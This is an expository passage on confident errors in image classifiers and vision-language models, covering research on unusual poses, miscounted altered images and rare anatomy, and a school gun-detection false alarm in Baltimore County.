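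Models that more often follow shape can be just as one-sided. Gavrikov and colleagues examined three open vision-language models that answered with a single option letter, and calculated softmax confidence over the letters. On the conflict images, confidence in the shape option and in the texture option was nearly always close to 0 or 100%. In one of the models, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two highest-ranked options were the shape and the texture for only 17.7% of the images, so someone who checked its second choice as well as its first would usually still have missed the shape, the texture or both.

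## Familiar objects seen from unusual angles

People recognise most familiar objects from almost any side. A school bus seen from below has a quite different outline but is mostly the same yellow, so a classifier that relies on surface appearance may still recognise it. Researchers have tested classifiers on turned objects using 3D computer models, whose position they can set exactly, and photographs of real objects in prescribed positions.

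### Rendered objects in random poses

For *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues bought 3D models of 30 objects that a self-driving car might meet, such as a school bus, a park bench and a traffic light. They used a rendering program to make pictures of each model on a plain grey background. Six numbers described the object's pose: three angles of rotation, two coordinates for its position in the frame, and its distance from the camera.

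The researchers mainly tested Inception-v3, a convolutional network from Google trained on ImageNet. On 36 ordinary views of each object it was right 83.2% of the time, with an average confidence of 78%, so it had no general difficulty with rendered pictures. The researchers then drew three million random poses per object. Inception-v3 was right on 3.09% of these for the median object, 3.48% for the school bus, 0.29% for the jeep and 49.88% for the umbrella.

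The 3% figure probably exaggerates the gap between the network and people. Some random poses put the object far away, where it looks small, and the network's correct answers were concentrated at short distances. Alcorn and colleagues did not test people on the poses, so it is unclear how many were easy for them. The effect of small changes is better evidence. The researchers took poses that the network had labelled correctly and changed one of the six numbers at random, 100 times for each. In a typical case, the smallest rotation that caused an error was between 8 and 10 degrees, and the smallest sideways shift was two pixels.

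Most wrong labels had low confidence, with a median of 21% compared with 41% for correct labels. But errors at 70% confidence or more occurred throughout the range of poses. At that level, the 30 objects received 797 different wrong labels, with a median of 240 per object. Even rare errors will turn up in millions of attempts per object, so these counts show how varied the confident errors are but are little guide to how frequent they are.

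The errors also appeared in other networks. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with at least 90% confidence. AlexNet mislabelled a median of 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 99.4%. These figures are weaker evidence of a common cause than they appear, because AlexNet also mislabelled 99.67% of poses drawn at random. The specific wrong labels are better evidence. Of 999 possible wrong labels, ResNet-50 gave the same one as Inception-v3 for 27.7% of the poses, and AlexNet did so for 10.1%. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different photograph collection, failed on 75.5% of the poses, compared with about 19% of the poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly with high confidence.

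One likely cause is that photographers prefer certain views. The researchers searched the roughly 1,300 ImageNet photographs of an object's class for a close match to a misclassified pose and found none. Objects that look alike from every side caused less trouble. Inception-v3 was wrong on only 4% or 5% of the poses of three soccer balls. It was wrong on almost half of the poses of a volleyball and a table-tennis ball, though it often gave a reasonable label such as "golf ball".

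Training on unusual poses helped only with the objects used in training. Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet with 1,300 misclassified pictures of each of the 30 objects. Its error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but its error on seven other objects from the same classes was still 89.2%. They suspected that the network had learned to recognise the grey background and the surface details of the 30 models. They thought many more 3D objects might help, but had no collection large enough to test this.

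To check that the errors were not limited to rendered images, the researchers found 150 photographs on the web that Inception-v3 mislabelled and reproduced each one using a 3D model in the same pose. The network also mislabelled 98.3% of the reproductions of photographs that looked unlike those in ImageNet.

### ObjectNet

In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) controlled the position of real objects. A phone app told paid online workers which household object to photograph, in which of four rooms, from which of three camera angles and in which of 50 rotations. The app displayed a box with labelled sides, such as the front and top of a chair, and turned it into the required position. It didn't show an example of the object, to avoid influencing the worker's choice. The worker then lined up the object with the box on the phone's screen, usually to within about 20 degrees. The researchers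 kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs taken by 5,982 workers. These cover 313 classes, of which 113 are also in ImageNet.

Six classifiers, from AlexNet to the best networks of 2018, were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet photographs than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. ResNet-152, for example, classified 29% of the ObjectNet photographs correctly. The newer networks did better on both collections, but the gap remained. In a preliminary test, seven people named the objects with about 95% accuracy.

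Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the drop in accuracy to the controls. Accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by about 15 points for room, 20 for rotation and 15 for camera angle. But they ranked the settings separately for each class before averaging, which produces a gap even where the setting makes no difference. Each class has about 160 photographs, or 40 per room. If a classifier had a 30% chance of being right on each photograph, whatever the room, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 10 to 15 points between the best and worst rooms. The rendered objects are cleaner evidence that pose matters, because only the pose changed between pictures.

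Unfamiliar cameras or homes might also explain the drop, in which case a little training on similar photographs should fix it. Retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet photographs per class raised accuracy from 29% to 39%, and using 64 per class raised it to 50%. On 11 other datasets, eight photographs per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average.

*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) raises a different objection, that part of the drop may come from clutter. Many ObjectNet photographs show several objects, and Barbu and colleagues gave the classifiers the whole scene, although ImageNet had trained them to label single objects. The paper proposes testing on the isolated object instead, and draws boxes around the objects in 18,574 photographs to do so. The objection is plausible because cropping also helped on ImageNet-A. However, Barbu and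 colleagues describe their objects as mostly central and rarely hidden, which counts against it.

Later models have recovered much of the loss. Bolya and colleagues' largest model averaged 86.6% over six test sets, including ObjectNet. If it had scored only 29% on ObjectNet, it would have needed an average of 98% on the other five. More training data seems to help with pose specifically. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 networks on rendered objects and found that accuracy was on average 29.5% lower for unusual poses than for upright ones. The drop was only 14.5% for the best network, a version of EfficientNet-L2 trained on a collection of 300 million images as well as ImageNet.

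### People, classifiers and vision-language models on the same poses

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues compared people and models on identical poses, which none of the work above did. They rendered 3D models of 51 kinds of object in 180 random rotations each, without a background, and ran the pictures through the same EfficientNet-L2. For each object they kept an upright view, a rotated view that the network labelled correctly and, if there was one, a rotated view that it got wrong. This produced 147 pictures.

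For each picture, people and models chose between the correct label and a wrong one, so guessing would give 50%. The wrong label was the one EfficientNet had given or, if it had been right, usually its second choice. Each of the 24 participants saw 49 of the pictures, with no object in more than one pose. Twelve saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other twelve for 150 milliseconds, followed by a flickering mask. Everyone then saw their pictures again with no time limit and took two seconds on average to answer.

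| | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
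| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

The five classifiers were among the best of their time at recognising objects in unusual poses, but even the most accurate, trained on 3.6 billion images, reached only 70.1%. They were nearly perfect when the objects were tilted by 10 degrees, so the rendered style did not cause their errors.

The researchers chose about half of the rotated pictures because EfficientNet had misclassified them, which biased the test against networks. But on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had labelled correctly, people were still nearly 100% accurate, while the best classifier was 82% accurate. The vision-language models' scores are also rough. The researchers counted any answer other than the two options as wrong, which may partly explain why Claude 3 Opus scored below chance. Rewording the question lowered Gemini's accuracy on the hardest pictures from 95% to 91%.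 All of these models are several generations old.

### The argument from viewing time

When images were shown for 40 milliseconds, people did about as well on unusual poses as the classifiers. A classifier performs the same computation on every image, so it cannot spend longer on a hard one. Ollikka and colleagues therefore suggest that people's advantage comes from further mental processing, which a mask interrupts if it appears too soon. This fits the psychologist Pierre Jolicoeur's 1985 finding that the time people take to name a drawing of an everyday object grows in proportion to how far it is turned from upright.

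The extra processing might consist of gathering more evidence, since coarse and fine details reach the visual areas at different times. It might also involve signals travelling back from later visual areas to earlier ones, which seems to begin after about 80 milliseconds. Eye movements and exchanges with other brain regions probably start too late to explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds, though they may help after that.

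The comparison with unlimited viewing may exaggerate the effect of time, because viewers were seeing each picture for the second time and had the two labels on the screen from the start. A viewer who knows that the picture shows either a stretcher or a matchstick can look for the difference. The comparison between 40 and 150 milliseconds avoids both problems, because each group had a single brief look and saw the labels afterwards. Accuracy still rose from 69.8% to 88.4%, so extra time does help people with unusual poses, but the last ten points gained with unlimited viewing may be partly due to the labels or to memory.

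There are signs that people's first impression already differs from a classifier's, which would count against the argument. At 40 milliseconds people usually recognised a stretcher that all five classifiers labelled a matchstick, probably because of its thin legs. Most people missed a jellyfish that all the classifiers got right. Ollikka and colleagues think that people at a glance rely more on overall structure and classifiers more on detail, though they base this on looking at examples. If they are right, people at 40 milliseconds and classifiers reach similar accuracy in different ways, and a classifier with more processing time might not improve as people do.

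A model that matched people without extra processing would be stronger evidence against the idea that such processing is needed. SigLIP only compares an image with each label, yet it closed about half of the gap between the classifiers and people with unlimited time. Gemini 1.5 closed almost all of the gap, even though the researchers asked it to answer in one or two words. They suggest that a vision-language model, like a person, can reconsider the image in light of the two labels, or that it may have trained on more pictures of rotated objects. The 3D models of the objects were available online, so Gemini might have been trained on them. Google has published too little about Gemini's training to settle the question.

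Recent work on 3D shape adds evidence on both sides. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested models that had learned from multiple views of natural scenes. These were the first models to match human accuracy on an established test of 3D shape perception without being trained on it. This suggests that the right training data can account for much of the accuracy that the argument attributes to time. Yet measurements of the models' internal responses also predicted how long people took to answer, so the images that took people longer seem to have been harder for the models too.

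### Rotation tests in 2026

The most direct test would be to let one model think for different lengths of time before naming objects in unusual poses. Nobody appears to have published one, even though many current models can reason at length before answering. The rotation tests of 2026 mostly measure whether models can judge or imagine a rotation, but a person doesn't need to do either consciously to name an upturned chair.

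*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) showed models two written characters and asked whether rotating the first would give the second. The models tended to answer "no". When the correct answer was "yes", GPT-5.2 was right on 53.4% of pairs for printed letters and 70.2% for handwritten characters from many scripts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 78.6% for printed letters and 55.1% for handwritten ones. In a similar test with pictures, models did well on photographs and much worse on sketches. The paper concludes that the models rely more on recognising what a picture shows than on its geometry. This may be enough to name a rotated object, as long as the model can recognise it.

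*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tested nine open models on 68 pairs of pictures whose meaning can change when they are turned upside down. The models had trouble predicting what a picture would show after the turn.

In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), twelve vision-language models compared two views of the same object, which is a harder task than naming it. They detected that the object had been turned in 87.8% of cases on average, and the strongest were nearly perfect, but the models were far worse than people at estimating the angle, even roughly. The paper also describes a method that extracts information about the rotation from a model's internal representation of the images and gives it back to the model as extra context. This improved the answers, so the models had already encoded something about the rotation that they were not using.

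## Five-legged dogs and other altered images shown to vision-language models

By 2025, vision-language models could name most familiar objects in photographs, and the best could do so even when the object was in an unusual pose. A model that recognises a dog in a photograph can use general knowledge to answer that it has four legs, without examining them, and it will almost always be right. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made pictures for which that answer is wrong.

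### Pictures with one element changed

For the animal pictures, the researchers had a language model list 100 well-known animals and had an image generator, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, draw each one from the side. The generator then added one leg to each animal. The researchers checked every picture by hand and kept one per animal if the wrong number of legs was clearly visible. This left 68 mammals with five legs and 23 birds with three.

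The prompt for a five-legged dog was "How many legs does this animal have?" or "Count the legs of this animal", with an instruction to answer with a number. The correct answer is five, and the familiar answer, which would be right for an ordinary dog, is four. The question mentions neither dogs nor the number four. Earlier tests of the same weakness often included the expectation in the question, so the wording alone might have caused a wrong answer.

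Another picture shows a shoe with four stripes instead of the three in the Adidas logo, and the question about the number of stripes doesn't name the brand. The researchers also added or removed a star or stripe on 20 national flags, removed or replaced one piece in the starting position of a chess game, and drew game boards with one row or column too many or too few. They altered well-known optical illusions so that the usual answer became false. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, surrounding circles make two equal circles look unequal, but in the altered version the two circles are unequal. They also invented grids in which the number of marks in each cell follows a rule that one cell breaks. No model could have learned the right answers for these grids in training.

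The whole set has 1,392 images, counting three sizes of each picture. Vo and colleagues rejected pictures that were poor quality or open to dispute, but did not reject any because a model got them right. The set therefore avoids the main distortion of adversarial filtering, although the researchers say that failures they had seen in models influenced its design.

### Results for the models of 2025

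The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. To check that the models could recognize the subjects, they first showed them 66 unaltered pictures, and all five models identified every subject and gave every count correctly. The table shows the models' average results on the main test.

| Subject | Correct answers | Familiar but wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
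| Animals | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Logos | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Average | 17.05% | 75.70% |

Average accuracy was 1.01% on birds with an extra leg and 2.50% on mammals. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not count the legs of any altered animal correctly. For the grids, the "familiar" answer is the number one would expect from the surrounding cells, so models can also follow a pattern that comes only from the picture itself.

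The average of 17.05% somewhat overstates how well the models did. The illusion questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing gives 50%, and half of the illusion pictures were unaltered. The average over the other six subjects is about 11.4%.

The researchers also asked directly, "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", and similar questions about the other subjects. The models answered correctly for every unaltered picture and for 25.11% of the altered ones. When shown the ordinary and the altered animal side by side and asked whether both had the same number of legs, they correctly answered "no" 11.76% of the time.

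As a check on whether the extra legs were hard to see, 78 people took the leg-counting test online. After reading the question, each person saw ten pictures, half of them altered, for a fixed time. People who had 2 seconds to look counted the legs correctly on 93.75% of the altered animals. Those who had 0.2 seconds were right on 50% and gave the familiar number on about a third. People who only glance at a picture therefore make the same kind of error as the models, though much less often. The test was easier for people in one respect, because they chose from a list of answers. The groups were also small, and the 16 people who had 2 seconds gave only 80 answers about altered animals in total.

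OpenAI's GPT-5, released later in 2025, scored 30.72% across the seven subjects. Most of the gain came from chess pieces, where it was right 84.72% of the time. It scored 4.76% on animals.

### Backgrounds, reasoning and pointing

Vo and colleagues cut the objects in photographs out of their surroundings. For flags, boards and other drawn images, they removed the context or changed it until the picture looked quite different from the familiar original. Average accuracy rose by 21.09 points, but only to 38.14%, and the share of familiar answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. The setting seems to help a model recognise the subject, which then leads it to give the familiar number.

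Instructions made little difference. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and use only what was visible added 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check added 2.70.

The effect of longer reasoning is less clear. On a subset of the questions, three models that can reason before answering were more accurate where they had used more reasoning tokens, until accuracy peaked at about 40%. With still more tokens accuracy fell, although the share of familiar answers kept falling. The researchers attribute the decline to "overthinking". But the models set the length of their own reasoning, and they may have reasoned longest about the pictures that were hardest for them, which would produce the same decline.

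A version of o4-mini that could crop and enlarge pictures used these tools on 29.66% of the questions. It answered 51.59% of those correctly, compared with 25.08% of all questions, but its accuracy on animals was 8.33% even with tools.

Models trained to mark the position of each object before counting did much better. Moondream, a model with only 2 billion weights, correctly counted the legs of 74.36% of the altered animals. Molmo-72B, a larger model of this type, was right on 90.11% of them when it marked the legs, but it often answered without marking them and was right on 48.90% overall. The pictures therefore contain enough information for a model to count the legs. However, Moondream got none of the patterned grids right.

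### Prior knowledge against the image

Vo and colleagues' explanation is that a model's memorised knowledge about a subject outweighs what the image shows. Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of what this could mean, although none of these studies fits it to a model:

odds of five legs against four = (odds before seeing the image) × P(image | five legs) / P(image | four legs).

Suppose one dog in 10,000 has five legs. If a clear image is a million times as likely given a five-legged dog as given a four-legged one, the final odds are 100 to 1 in favour of five. If the model treats the same image as only 100 times as likely, the final odds are 100 to 1 in favour of four, and the model will be about 99% confident in the wrong number. A model can therefore make a confident error because it reads the image poorly, or because it reads the image well but gives that reading too little weight in its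 answer.

Vo and colleagues tested whether the error came from the image encoder or the language model in LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. They trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals, and it was right 95.26% of the time. The same kind of classifier reached 89.08% on the output of the language model's last layer. The complete model was right on only 49.71% of the pictures, no better than guessing, because it answered "four" for nearly all of the five-legged animals. They conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it.

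The experiment has weaknesses. The five-legged animals went through an extra round of editing, so the classifier may have learned to detect traces of the editing as well as legs. The model's language component is also very small by current standards, with half a billion weights. The complete model counted poorly even where no familiar answer exists, and was right only 65.52% of the time on plain drawings of four or five rectangles.

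Another test also suggests that prior knowledge is only part of the cause. The researchers showed o4-mini examples of animals with normal and abnormal numbers of legs, then told it that the next animal had an unusual number. The model mostly stopped answering "four", and the share of familiar answers fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%. GPT-4.1 reached 60.81% accuracy with the same help.

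### CounterCount

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, tested the explanation on newer models and a wider range of subjects. They argue that the 2025 test mixed two difficulties, because some of its questions involve large numbers that models would miscount anyway, like the 19 lines in each direction on a Go board. CounterCount has 554 pairs of pictures, mostly with small counts, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. The pairs cover 379 subjects and 228 kinds of part. An image generator made each altered picture from the ordinary one, and the researchers checked every pair by hand.

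Twenty-five people looked at each picture for a few seconds and chose one of four numbers. The majority answer was right for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. A majority vote hides individual mistakes, so a single person would probably score a little lower.

The researchers then tested 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, with extended reasoning switched off. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, scored highest on the altered pictures, at 64.6%.

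The familiar count made up 77% of the models' wrong answers, which supports the idea that they rely on prior knowledge. If they simply could not count, their wrong answers should be spread over several numbers. The four answer options might have encouraged this pattern, since a model that guesses has few wrong numbers to choose from. But when the models completed a sentence freely, the familiar count still made up 39.3% of all answers, or about three quarters of the wrong ones.

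Removing a part also misled the models more than adding one. They gave the familiar count for 64–67% of pictures with a missing part, such as an animal with three legs instead of four, and for 22–36% of pictures with an added part. Smaller numbers are usually easier to count, so poor counting alone would not produce this result.

Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to make the models rely more on the image. Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", changed almost nothing, so the familiar answer must come from recognising the subject in the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and so did a warning that some images had been altered. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points.

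The researchers also intervened inside the 14 open models. When a model produces its answer, it gives each image patch an attention weight that determines how strongly the patch influences the answer. The model computes these weights from scores, using the same softmax formula that turns class scores into confidence. Adding log α to a patch's score z multiplies its term exp(z) by α, so α = 2 doubles the patch's weight relative to the unchanged patches. The researchers did this for the patches that contained the counted parts, in a small fraction of each model's attention units. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points on average. This is a generous estimate, because they tried 12 settings and reported the best one for each model.

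None of these changes raised average accuracy much above 50%. They show that prior knowledge influences the models' answers and that some usable evidence is available inside the models, but they do not explain most of the gap between models and people.

Models did much better on CounterCount than on the 2025 test. They may have improved, but many of the new alterations are also more conspicuous. A giraffe with five heads, for example, is easier to notice than a dog with a fifth leg similar to the other four.

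The two studies had different results on model size. Vo and colleagues found that larger open models gave the familiar answer more often than smaller ones from the same family. The rate was 67.94% for the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and 52.56% for the 7-billion version. In CounterCount, larger models generally gave fewer familiar answers, except in the Gemma-3 family.

### Rare anatomy in medical images

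Generated pictures of impossible animals are very different from the images that models are used on in practice. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) used real medical images instead. The researchers collected 100 images of rare anatomy that people are born with, such as a sixth finger, organs in mirror-image positions, or kidneys fused into a single horseshoe shape. The images came from public sources and included X-rays, CT scans, ultrasound images and photographs. The researchers paired them with 100 images of typical anatomy and asked models the same 34 basic questions about both groups, such as how many fingers a hand has or which side of the body the tip of the heart is on. Each question has a definite answer, and the answer for a rare case always differs from the usual one.

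Across 25 models, average accuracy was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on rare anatomy. GPT-5 (43.9%), Llama 4 Maverick (40.8%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (40.0%) did best on rare anatomy. Three medical students with little experience in radiology scored 91.2% on the typical cases and 83.0% on the rare ones, so they did not find all of the images easy.

The models again erred by giving the usual answer. They counted five fingers on 74% of the hands with more than five, and two kidneys in 96% of the images of a single fused kidney.

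Accuracy on rare anatomy barely changed with model size in the Qwen3-VL family. It was 25.0% for the smallest model, with 2 billion weights, and 25.9% for the largest, with 235 billion. Mayer and colleagues also tested reasoning more directly than Vo and colleagues had, by setting GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to low, medium and high levels of reasoning. Accuracy on rare cases differed by 1 to 4 points across the levels and did not consistently rise or fall with more reasoning. Telling the models that the image might show non-standard anatomy raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points for seven of eight models and lowered it by 6 points for the eighth.

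In another experiment, Mayer and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draw a box around every finger, kidney or other structure in question, then counted the boxes. The count was correct for 83.7% of the typical images and 9.9% of the rare ones. They take this as a sign that the model fails before it puts its answer into words. They also compared the representations that image encoders produced and found little separation between typical and rare anatomy. This seems to conflict with the 95.26% accuracy of the classifier that told four-legged from five-legged animals. Both analyses averaged over the image patches, which can blur small differences, and Mayer and colleagues say that the lack of clear separation does not show that the information is missing. They think that weak visual representations and strong expectations probably both contribute.

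Their last experiment shows that a model's default answer isn't always the anatomically typical one. When the researchers asked about treatment instead of asking the models to count, three models were much more accurate on the rare cases than on the typical ones. The models tended to pick the more cautious option, which was usually correct for a rare case and wrong for a normal patient. Their total score was close to what they would have scored without the images.

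### Counting and tracing without a familiar answer

In all of these tests the models could usually recognise the subject, and recognising it seems to have contributed to the error. The leading models can now usually name a clearly visible object, but counting its parts is a separate task. If models miscounted only because they fell back on a familiar answer, they should count well when no familiar answer exists.

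*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a test called ActiveVision, which has 17 kinds of task with five pictures each. Some ask for a count, such as the number of separate regions of grassland in an aerial photograph. Others require the viewer to follow a path, such as a tangled rope, and list the labelled points along it in order. The rest involve comparing details in different places, such as finding every fabric patch whose outline matches a template. A program generated each layout at random and recorded the correct answer, and an image model then turned the layout into a realistic picture. The answers vary widely, so a model gains little by guessing a typical one.

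Three people scored 97.6%, 96.5% and 94.1%, an average of 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 9 of the 85 items, or 10.6%. It solved none in 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved three items, or 3.5%. Both were among the leading models at the time, but their makers have since released newer ones. More reasoning barely improved the scores.

With five pictures per task, the results for single tasks are rough, but the overall gap is too large to be due to chance. Because only a completely correct answer counts, the scores may understate how well the models do each step. If a model followed each step of a path correctly 80% of the time, independently of the other steps, it would complete a ten-step path only about 11% of the time. People make so few errors per step that the same rule hardly lowers their scores.

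Zhang and colleagues conclude that models lack "active observation", the habit of looking back at an image to check one guess after another. A person tracing a rope does this with eye movements, whereas a typical vision-language model encodes the image once and reasons from the result. Another possible cause is that the encoding is too coarse to separate two crossing ropes, in which case looking again at the same encoding would not help. When the researchers gave the task to coding agents, which can write and run image-analysis programs, accuracy rose to between 24.7% and 50.6%. The agents often failed to notice when their programs went wrong on the realistic pictures.

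These errors can't come from memorised facts about a familiar subject. They suggest that weak counting and tracing also contributed to the failures on the five-legged animals, as they did when o4-mini stopped answering "four" but still miscounted.

### How sure the models are

A wrong count is a confident error only if the model also gives it high confidence. Vo and colleagues measured confidence for two of their five models. They ran the whole test five times and, after each answer, sent a second message asking the model how confident it was.

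| | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19.54% | 16.23% |
| Average stated confidence | 84.73% | 97.77% |
| Agreement between five runs | 90.82% | 94.75% |

By both measures of confidence, the two models were very sure of themselves. The averages cover right and wrong answers together, but they still set a lower limit for the wrong ones. If a is the accuracy and c the average stated confidence, then the average confidence of the wrong answers is at least

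(c − a) / (1 − a),

a value it reaches only if the model gave 100% to every correct answer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the limit is about 97%, and for o4-mini about 81%.

The models were rating their own answers, which raises stated confidence in text-only models, but this probably doesn't explain a gap of 65 points in one model and 82 in the other.

There is less evidence about how confident the models of 2026 were. CounterCount measures accuracy and the share of familiar answers, neither of which shows how sure a model was. Repeating the questions would not have helped with its open models, because the researchers had them always pick the most probable next word, which normally produces the same answer every time. ActiveVision's score likewise depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

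High confidence in a familiar answer can be reasonable on average. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney. Ignoring other rare conditions, a model that always answered "two separate kidneys" with 99.8% confidence would be calibrated but wrong about every patient with a horseshoe kidney. This is the same grouping loss as with the upside-down chairs.

Mayer and colleagues told their models that they could reply "Unsure". On average, the models did so for 2.5% of the rare cases and 3.1% of the typical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick never did, though each had got about 60% of the rare cases wrong in the main test.

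## A school gun detector that flagged a bag of chips

On 20 October 2025, a false alert from a camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, ended with police pointing guns at a 16-year-old who had been eating Doritos. The system, made by the Virginia company Omnilert, searches security camera images for firearms. The error resembles those in ImageNet-A, where a classifier gets an ordinary photograph badly wrong, but it is harder to classify because several people also looked at the image that evening and disagreed about it.

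### The alert and the police response

The school district introduced Omnilert in 2023 and has had it in all its schools since spring 2024. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) described the intended procedure in its *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*. When the software finds an object with certain characteristics of a firearm, it sends an alert, which trained staff in the district's safety department validate or cancel. They notify the police if they validate it, and otherwise the process ends. Principals and other staff receive alerts and cancellations only for their information.

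At Kenwood, Omnilert's monitoring team checked the image before the district did. A company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that the image "closely resembled a gun being held", so the team verified it and forwarded it within seconds.

The student, Taki Allen, was waiting outside with three friends for a ride home after football practice. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, the district's executive director of school safety, its safety manager and a member of the county police department had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

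According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* (2026), the students later alleged in a legal complaint that at least six police cars came, and that officers, many with guns drawn, ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. The principal's letter to the school community, which CBS News quoted in *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling*, mentions a search of only one person. In both accounts, the police found no weapon.

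### The inspector's findings

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and reported to the district the following month. According to The Baltimore Banner, the inspector found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand rather than to the chip bag. Allen was holding something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, near his hip or pocket. Tsui and Sottile's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* quotes a similar description that Allen gave a television station: "it was two hands and one finger out". Omnilert's spokesman also mentioned the lighting and the colouring of the bag. These explanations were all given after the fact. Li and colleagues could highlight the parts of a photograph that led a network to its label, but outsiders cannot do the same here because Omnilert has not released the Kenwood image.

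The inspector also examined how the principal missed the cancellation. The alert arrived as a text message with a link to a video. The principal opened the link, paused the video and enlarged the student's hand. The inspector noted that someone doing this on a phone could overlook the cancellation message. The principal reported noticing it only after trying to contact the safety staff and hearing from police that officers had cleared the school grounds.

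Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The district told investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but it provided no attendance records. The inspector recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same thing, and that school leaders and police train twice a year. WMAR-2 News, in *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, also reported a finding that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

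Some people had complained to the inspector that the software flags students of colour more often than others. Allen is Black. The inspector found no bias, and The Banner reports that the software considers only the moving object, not a person's race or gender. But a detector that never receives race as an input can still make more mistakes on, say, dark hands in poor light, so settling the question would take a comparison of false alert rates between groups. Allen's grandfather still believes that bias played a part. He also asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no test of the software could answer.

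The inspector found that staff across the district had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% required notifying the police. The lawsuit describes this as more than 99% false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. That does not quite follow, because an alert about a realistic toy gun may not require police even though the software was right that the object looked like a gun. Jason Stoddard, who is responsible for school safety in Charles County, another Maryland district with Omnilert, told The Banner that his team contacts parents when students have been playing with toy weapons. The share of alerts set off by things like chip bags could therefore be well below 99%. Stoddard also said that his district had had no false positives, which may reflect a narrower definition. In Charles County,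 alerts go only to the security team, because "principals are not security experts".

### The lawsuit and the defence

Allen and the other three students sued on 17 November 2026 in Baltimore County Circuit Court, as Eberhart (2026) reports in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*. The defendants are Omnilert, the school board, the county, the principal, the safety director and several police officers. The students claim unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. They want damages and an order barring the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. No court has yet ruled on their allegations.

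According to the complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, the alert had a confidence of 90%. The students allege that the three officials who cancelled it had recognised a bag of chips. They say that more than ten minutes later the principal opened the original alert, took a screenshot of Allen and sent it to the school resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, the students' lawyer, Lon Engel, describes this as overriding the cancellation, but according to the inspector the principal had not noticed the cancellation. The students also allege that the responding officers had the screenshot but drew their guns without looking at it. Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, quotes their allegation that officials used the technology with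 "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts".

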